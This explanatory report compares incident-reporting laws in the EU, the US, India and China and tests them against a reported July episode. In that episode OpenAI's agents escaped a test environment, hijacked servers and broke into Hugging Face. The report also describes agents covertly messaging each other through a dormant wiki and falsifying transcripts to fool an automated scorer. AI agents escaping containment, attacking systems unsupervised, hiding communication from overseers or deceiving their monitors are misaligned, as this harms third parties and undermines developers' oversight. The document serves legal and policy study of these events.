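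| US electricity standard | Determination that an intruder compromised a protected system | 1 hour | Within 7 days of new findings | Industry information-sharing centre and CISA |
| US bank rule | Determination that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours | None fixed | The bank's main federal regulator |
| US stock-market rule | Determination that the incident is material to investors | 4 business days | Amendments as facts emerge | The public, through a securities filing |

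In the hypothetical case, the power company's engineer noticed the strange account at 9 a.m. on Monday, and its analysts concluded at 3 p.m. that the intrusion was serious. An Indian company would have to report by 3 p.m. that same day. A European company would have to send its first warning under NIS2 by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. A US bank in the same position would have until 3 a.m. on Wednesday, and a company reporting under CIRCIA would have until 3 p.m. on Thursday. If the power company had listed shares and its managers decided on Monday that investors needed to know, the filing would be due on Friday. Managers often take much longer to decide, although they are not allowed to delay unreasonably.

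The American electricity standard sets different reporting deadlines for successful break-ins and attempts. This intruder never reached the computers that run the substations, so the company would have until the end of Tuesday to report the attempt. If the intruder had reached them, the company would have had one hour to report it after its staff concluded that this had happened. If an AI agent tried thousands of routes in, the electricity standard, unlike CIRCIA, could produce a warning before the agent found one that worked.

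#### The European stages

In the first warning under NIS2, a company only has to indicate, where it can, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notice adds severity, impact and technical traces, and the likely root cause is not due until the final report. The national response team should send initial feedback within 24 hours of the warning where possible, and must offer practical guidance if the company asks for it. This help gives companies a better incentive to report than most of these laws offer.

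The directive takes effect through each member state's own laws, which several countries were late in passing. Hugging Face, which offers cloud services and has an office in Paris, could plausibly be covered. For cloud companies, a 2024 implementing regulation counts an unauthorised and apparently malicious break-in as significant if it could severely disrupt operations. The agents' administrator access seems to meet that test, even though they did not shut anything down.

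DORA sets the more demanding schedule for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm that takes more than 24 hours to recognise that an incident is major must report it within four hours of recognising this. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks cannot do so for their first two reports. The July agents did most of their work at Hugging Face over a weekend, so this exception could be harmful if the intruders were AI systems.

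#### Asia's short deadlines

India requires companies to report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, which leaves the least room for argument about when the period started. They may send what they know within six hours and add the rest later. The government's list of reportable events is broad and includes suspicious activity affecting AI systems. That entry covers AI systems as targets, so CERT-In would not learn from it alone that an AI had attacked someone else.

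China's rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report to their sector regulator and the police. In the worst cases, the regulator must notify the national authorities within another half hour. Setting a deadline for the official who receives a report is unusual, but a good idea for any system meant to support emergency decisions. However, the operator must judge an incident's severity to know whether the one-hour duty applies, and severity depends partly on figures such as financial losses or the number of people whose data leaked. Early estimates of these figures could be far too low during an intrusion by an AI agent.

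#### American banks, contractors and listed companies

The bank rule is the least bureaucratic of the American rules. A bank can telephone or email its regulator, and the rule prescribes no form. The 36 hours start only when the bank determines that an incident has materially disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to do so. The bank's technology suppliers must also warn it as soon as possible about serious disruptions lasting four hours or more. An AI company that ran a bank's customer service could have to give such a warning, but a data theft that interrupted nothing might not require one.

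The stock-market rule is meant to inform investors, so it would be a poor source of emergency warnings. It also requires companies to make their filings public, so an intruder could learn that the victim had noticed the attack. A company can delay its filing if the attorney general finds that publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

Federal contractors that handle sensitive government information are also set to face a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). The deadline could apply to AI developers whose government work involves such information.

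One incident can easily require an American company to file several of these reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may have to report to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Under CIRCIA, a company could skip the report to CISA if it had already sent substantially the same information to another agency in a similar time, and that agency had an agreement to share it. The proposed rule named no existing rule that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a simpler remedy, a single portal where companies could file reports under several EU laws.

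#### A report from the maker of the broken product

The Cyber Resilience Act puts the reporting duty on the product's manufacturer, which may be neither the victim nor the AI developer. Since 11 September 2026, anyone who makes software or connected devices for the EU market has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in the product, and to send a further notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available or, for a severe incident affecting the product's security, a month after the 72-hour notice.

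That duty took effect two months after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through JFrog's Artifactory in July. If the same thing happened today, JFrog would have to warn the EU within a day of learning about it, and other users of the software might hear of the flaw before OpenAI had finished investigating its agents. But the act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, so JFrog's lawyers would have to decide whether an AI agent trying to pass a test fits that definition.

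## The EU AI Act's two sets of rules for serious incidents

The EU's AI Act also requires makers to report serious incidents, under two separate articles. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or running a power grid. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's name for the most powerful models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and Article 73 will apply from December 2027.

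Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Industry has criticised many of these terms as confusing. It is unclear, for example, whether a serious blackout that lasts an afternoon is "irreversible". The power comes back, but a regulator might count the factory output lost in the meantime as irreversible, while a company with two days to file a report probably would not.

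One failure can fall under both articles. Suppose a European company sells a grid-control tool built on a large American model, and the tool causes a reportable blackout on Monday the 1st. Once both sets of rules apply, the company has two days, until Wednesday the 3rd, to report to its national authority. Its engineers then trace the fault to the underlying model and tell its developer on Thursday the 11th. Under the code of practice that accompanies Article 55, the developer also has two days to tell the AI Office, so its report is due on Saturday the 13th, ten days after the first company's.

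Article 73 would not normally apply to an AI agent that breaks into a power company's systems, because nobody sold the agent to the company as a grid-control tool. Any duty to report would have to come from Article 55.

### High-risk systems under Article 73

The Act defines high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

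The company that sells the system, which the Act calls the provider, reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or finds such a link reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider that establishes the link on day three must therefore report then rather than wait for the deadline.

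Not all lawyers read the 15-day limit this way. Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines start only once the provider knows about the incident and has found a likely link to its system. If finding the link takes three weeks, the report is six days overdue under the plain wording, but under Taylor Wessing's reading the period has just begun. The firm's reading is defensible, because an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, and a provider could say it was not aware of one until it knew that. But the 15-day limit would then have very little effect, since the provider must already report immediately once it finds the link.

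Two types of incident have shorter limits:

- After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident.
- After a serious disruption of infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries), it has two days from learning of the incident. The text does not mention a causal link here.

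The reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and two days match those in the EU's medical device rules. This approach suits products whose maker and owner are known. For example, a hospital with a faulty pump can read the manufacturer's name on the label.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Article 73 sets no date for the complete report.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, so it could send a short message and start work minutes later. The ban covers only investigations, so it does not stop a provider from switching off a dangerous system to protect people, although a shutdown can erase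 the machine's memory.

A rule like this might have preserved evidence on 5 July, when OpenAI's responders rebuilt a hijacked server within hours. But Article 73 was not in force then, and it would not have covered OpenAI's research agents anyway. Article 55 does not contain a similar ban.

#### The organisation that uses the system

The Act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk system its deployer, and deployers will often see the harm first. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report under Article 73. The Commission's draft guidance is for both deployers and providers, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

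This gives the authorities a second source of reports, which they would not have had in July. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents, so it was not their deployer and had no duty under the AI Act to report what they did. It also did not know whose agents they were.

Some providers will have less to report under Article 73 because other laws already require them to report incidents. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a hospital's diagnostic system injured patients, its provider would therefore report the injuries under the medical device rules.

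#### The guidance and the new dates

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not seem to have published a final version. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, that reflects the July 2026 changes to the Act, still lists the text as a draft.

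The draft covers how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a provider becomes aware of one, so it could settle the argument about the 15 days. Taylor Wessing says that for property damage, the draft takes into account how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. If the final text keeps this approach, an AI system deleting a company's database might not count as a serious incident when the company has a good backup.

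Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act still shows that date. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Latvijas Banka, incident reporting will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also gives 2027 and 2028 for the high-risk rules in general.

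Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as applying to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The delay probably affects Article 73 too because Chapter III contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, no system can meet it, so Article 73 has no systems to cover.

Once the duty applies, a provider that does not report can be fined. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

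### General-purpose models under Article 55

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report this to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". Article 55 does not set a deadline in days.

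The rules for models that pose systemic risk apply to few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The experts who wrote the safety and security chapter of the code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They also warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

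Under that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code commits to sending the AI Office a first report within two, five, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. "Exceptional circumstances" can excuse a late report. The table compares these deadlines with those in Article 73.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Article 55 and the code) |
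|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who reports | The company that sells the system | The developer of the model |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |
| Clock start for the latest date | Awareness of the incident | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Serious infrastructure disruption | 2 days | 2 days |
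| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed date | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

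Under the code, a developer has two or five days to report an incident, counted from when it learns that its own model was involved. It must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm.

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that it was involved, and what the developer has done or plans to do. It must also say what, if anything, the developer recommends that the authorities do. This recommendation could be the most valuable item in an emergency, because it gives the developer an obvious place to say, for example, that other companies should replace their passwords immediately. The developer records in the report anything it does not yet know.

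The developer can leave the root-cause analysis for later reports, but it must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. The drafters wanted developers to start collecting information before anything went wrong, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident.

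#### A cyberattack is missing from the definition

The code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks or the copying of a model's weights. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, and the code's glossary says that the Act's definitions prevail. A developer could therefore argue that stealing a company's source code is not a serious incident unless it also causes one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property.

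The Commission would probably take a broader view. The code states that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, and the five-day deadline would cover very little if most data thefts fell outside it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have also confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. But neither they nor the drafters can change the Act's definition, so a company contesting a fine would have a credible argument.

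#### Who has signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

Companies that have not signed the code must still obey Article 55, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they need to demonstrate compliance in other ways. They have not agreed to a specific deadline for reporting "without undue delay". If Meta took three weeks to report a cyberattack by one of its models, the Commission would probably cite the code's five-day deadline as a standard, and Meta would object that it had not agreed to that deadline.

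The Digital Omnibus did not change any of this. It also did not delay the AI Office's enforcement powers, which began in August as planned (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In July, therefore, OpenAI was already subject to Article 55, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

### What OpenAI filed in July

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article about a different incident that OpenAI had not reported. The filing date does not seem to be public, but OpenAI informed the Commission privately before it disclosed the intrusion publicly on 21 July.

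If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, when it and Hugging Face linked their investigations, its five-day deadline was 25 July. A private notice on 20 or 21 July met that deadline if it contained the required information or if a proper report followed by 25 July. The first update would have been due on 22 August at the latest. OpenAI shut down the last known version of the models on 29 July, and if the incident counted as resolved that day, the final report was due by 27 September. The definition of "resolved" also requires steps to reduce the related risks, which could make the final report due later.

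On this evidence, OpenAI probably met the code's first deadline days early. But the Commission heard about the intrusion roughly a week after the agents left Hugging Face's network, and a report on the last day allowed would have arrived 12 days after they left.

The code would have produced an earlier warning only if OpenAI had reported the takeover of its own server. Its responders discovered the takeover on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials that night, so they seem to have known that the company's models were involved. A report within five days would have arrived by 10 July, the day before data first left Hugging Face. But it is doubtful that the takeover was a serious incident. An internal server went down for a few hours, and OpenAI knew of no harm to anyone outside the company, so on 6 July it could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

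### Whether OpenAI had to report

OpenAI's filing does not settle whether the law required it. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can file as a precaution. In a Lawfare commentary, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the July intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

#### The case for a duty

OpenAI's agents ran on two models, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, points out that Sol is available in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents involving it. Sol ran only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but that may be enough to require a report, because the rule also covers harm that a model led to indirectly.

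In the code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including versions of the most advanced models with limited safeguards or none. OpenAI could answer that the agents were not running the product it sells, since it had reduced Sol's safeguards for the test, but this definition makes that a weak answer.

Causation is harder to establish. Nobody has published an account that separates what Sol's agents contributed from what the research model's agents did. If the attack would have gone the same way without Sol's agents, a lawyer could argue that Sol was present but did not lead to the breach. However, the agents shared credentials and techniques on one message board, so separating their contributions may be impossible. The sensible course would be to report the incident on the basis of reasonable suspicion.

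#### The case against

Opponents of a duty to report first point out that an unreleased research model ran most of the agents. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. Küsters (2026), an analyst at the Centre for European Policy, concludes that the July intrusion therefore likely falls outside the reporting rules.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in that breach.

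#### Where the arguments part

The two sides agree about what happened. Their first disagreement is about which model to consider. The research exemption protects work on a model before its release, so it seems unlikely to cover Sol once Sol was on sale. There is probably a duty to report if it is enough that a released model took part in the attack, but probably not if only the model mainly responsible counts.

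The two sets of rules also differ over what happens when a model escapes a test. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems. The argument for a duty to report is that an agent running commands on another company's servers is in the real world in the ordinary sense, and lawmakers presumably exempted research because they expected it to stay in the laboratory. The argument against is that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which a company runs to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face, so the developer has the better argument on the literal wording.

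The *Code of Practice* offers regulators another route. It includes a commitment to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (Zacherl, 2025, an unofficial web edition). According to an introductory passage in the safety chapter, the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI signed the code, so it has promised to report some incidents that happen before release. But the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and a company could argue that it creates no duty where the Act creates none. It is also unclear whether the lifecycle commitment covers a model that never reaches the market, and the research model presumably never will, because OpenAI has deactivated it.

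Much of this argument could be unnecessary if OpenAI's research model came from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a product already on sale in Europe. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a company develops from one such run as a single model, so it could say that the research model was on the market all along. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the two came from the same run, but the AI Office could ask.

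The July intrusion was probably reportable because Sol took part. Without Sol, the agents could have taken the same credentials from the same servers, but the duty to report would have depended on a contested reading of the exemption. This is a poor basis for a reporting rule because it leaves the Act's coverage weakest while a developer's newest and most capable models are still inside the company. They spend their first months there, often with safeguards switched off for testing. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are now asking whether the law should cover models that companies are still testing.

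### Incidents that caused little harm

Whether the rules cover OpenAI's other incidents depends on what counts as "serious". In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, posting about 18,000 times. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted in ways nobody intended.

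News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported this to the Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, and linked in support to its own earlier article about the same remarks by Regnier. The Next Web's account seems slightly stronger because it has a named official confirming the report, but Euractiv's is later.

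In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI had to file a report, if it did file one. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and posts on an abandoned wiki fall well short of serious harm to property. If the episode was a serious incident, the report was probably late, because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

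The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software. Independent security researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

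Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but the company could also be relying on the research exemption, or it may believe that nothing harmful happened. A failed break-in is not a serious incident under any reading of the definition, even if it nearly succeeded.

The code calls such an event a near miss. Hennis points out that the Act never uses the term, while the code makes near misses a reason for a developer to reassess its safety measures. They can also appear in the section of an incident report on patterns that may be connected with the incident. But a near miss alone does not require a report. At most, the code required OpenAI to learn internally from the alert of 27 June.

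In mid-September, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment, which it said would speed up disclosure, and revealed several more cases at the same time. This is a useful step, but a company can change its own framework whenever it likes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation either, so the AI Office receives the developer's own analysis of root causes.

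## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to a developer's unreleased models as well as its products, so they avoid the European dispute over research models. Their weakness is that they generally require too much harm before a developer must report. OpenAI's agents took over another company's servers in July, and a California official later told legislators that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it.

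### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. AGORA's copy of the text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the company. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million has extra duties as a "large frontier developer", but smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

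According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world because they apply to anyone whose models users in those states can access.

These laws do not cover every important model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would not have to report even a serious incident involving one of those models, although SB 53 encourages developers to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a covered model, but the legislature would have to enact any change.

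### What a developer must send, and when

The developer must send the ordinary report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, and the report can be very brief. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to. A company that reported an unexplained loss of control and found the cause five days later could lawfully withhold the cause. CIRCIA and the EU's code of practice would require an update.

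Developers must give the 24-hour warning of an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. But the duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of those require that somebody has already been harmed. Suppose a developer learns that its agents have entered a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators. Unless the agents also deceived the developer, this would not be a critical safety incident until a patient was hurt. Until then, SB 53 would not require the developer to call the hospital or the police, though the developer probably would anyway.

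Hugging Face could have tried to report the intrusion through the state's public portal in July, but it would have had to explain why the intrusion qualified without knowing which model was responsible. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services.

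Large developers must send the office a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May, but because the summaries cover assessments rather than events, the incident would have appeared in one only if somebody had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

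The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow the safety framework it must publish. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law sets no fine for smaller developers.

Enforcement is hard for the public to follow. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

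### The July intrusion against the definition

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The July intrusion injured nobody, so it does not qualify. Even if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report under this category until the theft injured or killed someone.

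Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It must also give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The July agents' conduct fits this second condition well, since they carried out a cyberattack unsupervised and escaped OpenAI's control, but the damage does not come close to the $1 billion threshold. The law counts damage to intangible property, which should include software and data, but not a fall in a company's share value, and nobody has published a loss anywhere near that size.

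The law also covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even one minor injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but again nobody was injured.

#### Deceiving the developer

The remaining category covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but it need not cause injury or damage.

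Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI applied these conditions to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They found that the event might meet some of the conditions but probably not all. They were unsure whether there had been deception, because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means available to solve their task.

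METR's review in August filled part of that gap by showing that agents had falsified some of their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. A scorer that looks for cheating is arguably part of a developer's monitoring, so the case for deception is stronger than it was in July. OpenAI could answer that its monitors' logs were unaffected and that there was little sign the agents had tried to deceive people.

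Sources disagree more clearly about SB 53's exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because the exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure whether models could exploit a known software flaw, so Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exclusion.

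They consider the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from a catastrophe. The law's wording also ties the increased risk to the manner of the deception, and the falsified records that METR found were small and easy to spot. The frightening part of the incident was the hacking. One could reply that an unsupervised cyberattack is among the acts the law associates with catastrophe, and that a successful attack on a real company is better evidence of the danger than a test score, but both points concern the hacking rather than the deception.

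So a developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Covino and colleagues also judged that the intrusion likely fell below the thresholds in all three states. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Snow is deputy director of the office's homeland security division, so his statement is good evidence of how California reads the law. But the hearing was 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts, and the office might view a similar case differently if it had such evidence from the start.

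Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after the July intrusion, and these also did not trigger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The companies disclosed all of these incidents voluntarily. KQED points out that officials in Sacramento and Washington cannot tell how many others have happened at companies that did not disclose them.

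### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 just before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the date as 6 July, and Latham & Watkins gives 7 July.

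The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both enacted, use the same computing threshold as California and define a critical safety incident in almost the same words.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
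| Clock start | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
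| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law is slightly ambiguous about when the reporting clock starts. A developer has 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that suspected an incident on Monday and confirmed it on Friday might argue that its 72 hours began on Friday. That argument should fail, because the reasonable-belief test is meant to prevent that kind of delay. Illinois avoided the ambiguity by omitting determination as a starting point.

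In the earlier power company example, the developer confirmed on day 52 that its model was responsible, so its report to California was due on day 67. If its staff had reasonably believed this on day 50, its reports to New York and Illinois would have been due on day 53, two weeks before California's. Two of those days come from starting the clock at reasonable belief instead of confirmation, and the other twelve come from the shorter deadline.

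#### Whether the shorter deadline matters

The extra two weeks could matter a lot in a qualifying incident. If a runaway agent disrupted a hospital and injured one patient, New York would learn of it in time to warn other hospitals, but California might not unless patients were still in imminent danger.

The shorter deadline makes no difference if the developer doesn't have to report an incident like the one in July. If the new laws had been in force and had covered the intrusion, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell New York and Illinois and until 4 August to tell California, assuming the deadlines ran from 20 July, when the two companies linked their investigations. OpenAI published its own statement on 21 July. A broader definition would therefore have entitled the states to a report, but not to an earlier warning than the public got.

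A report under the deception category could also come well after the incident under any of the three laws. METR's reviewers did not learn that agents had falsified transcripts until their last visit to OpenAI, which ended on 16 August. If OpenAI had learned of it at the same time and the other conditions were met, the report would have been due on 19 August in New York and on 31 August in California. By 19 August, the agents had been out of Hugging Face's network for more than a month.

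#### Powers that could matter more

New York's office can write regulations and may consider "additional reporting" requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers about serious escapes that hurt nobody. It has a reasonable argument for doing so, because the text does not limit the additional requirements to critical safety incidents. Developers would object that the legislature chose a narrow definition of those incidents and that the office cannot widen it. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power, though that office can write rules recognising federal reporting standards.

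New York also requires large developers to name three contacts who can answer inquiries from the state. The law does not require these contacts to be available at night, but an official who suspected an AI was behind an attack would at least know whom to call. Illinois has the same requirement.

Only Illinois sends every developer's report directly to the attorney general, who can also sue the company. This could speed up enforcement, but it might make the company's lawyers more cautious about what it writes.

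From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must examine the company's internal controls. The framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an audit could examine some of the decisions that OpenAI excluded from METR's review, such as letting the test continue on 27 June. But the audit report might arrive many months later, and the company may redact it before giving it to the state.

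### Why the definition is narrow

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and dropped independent audits. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

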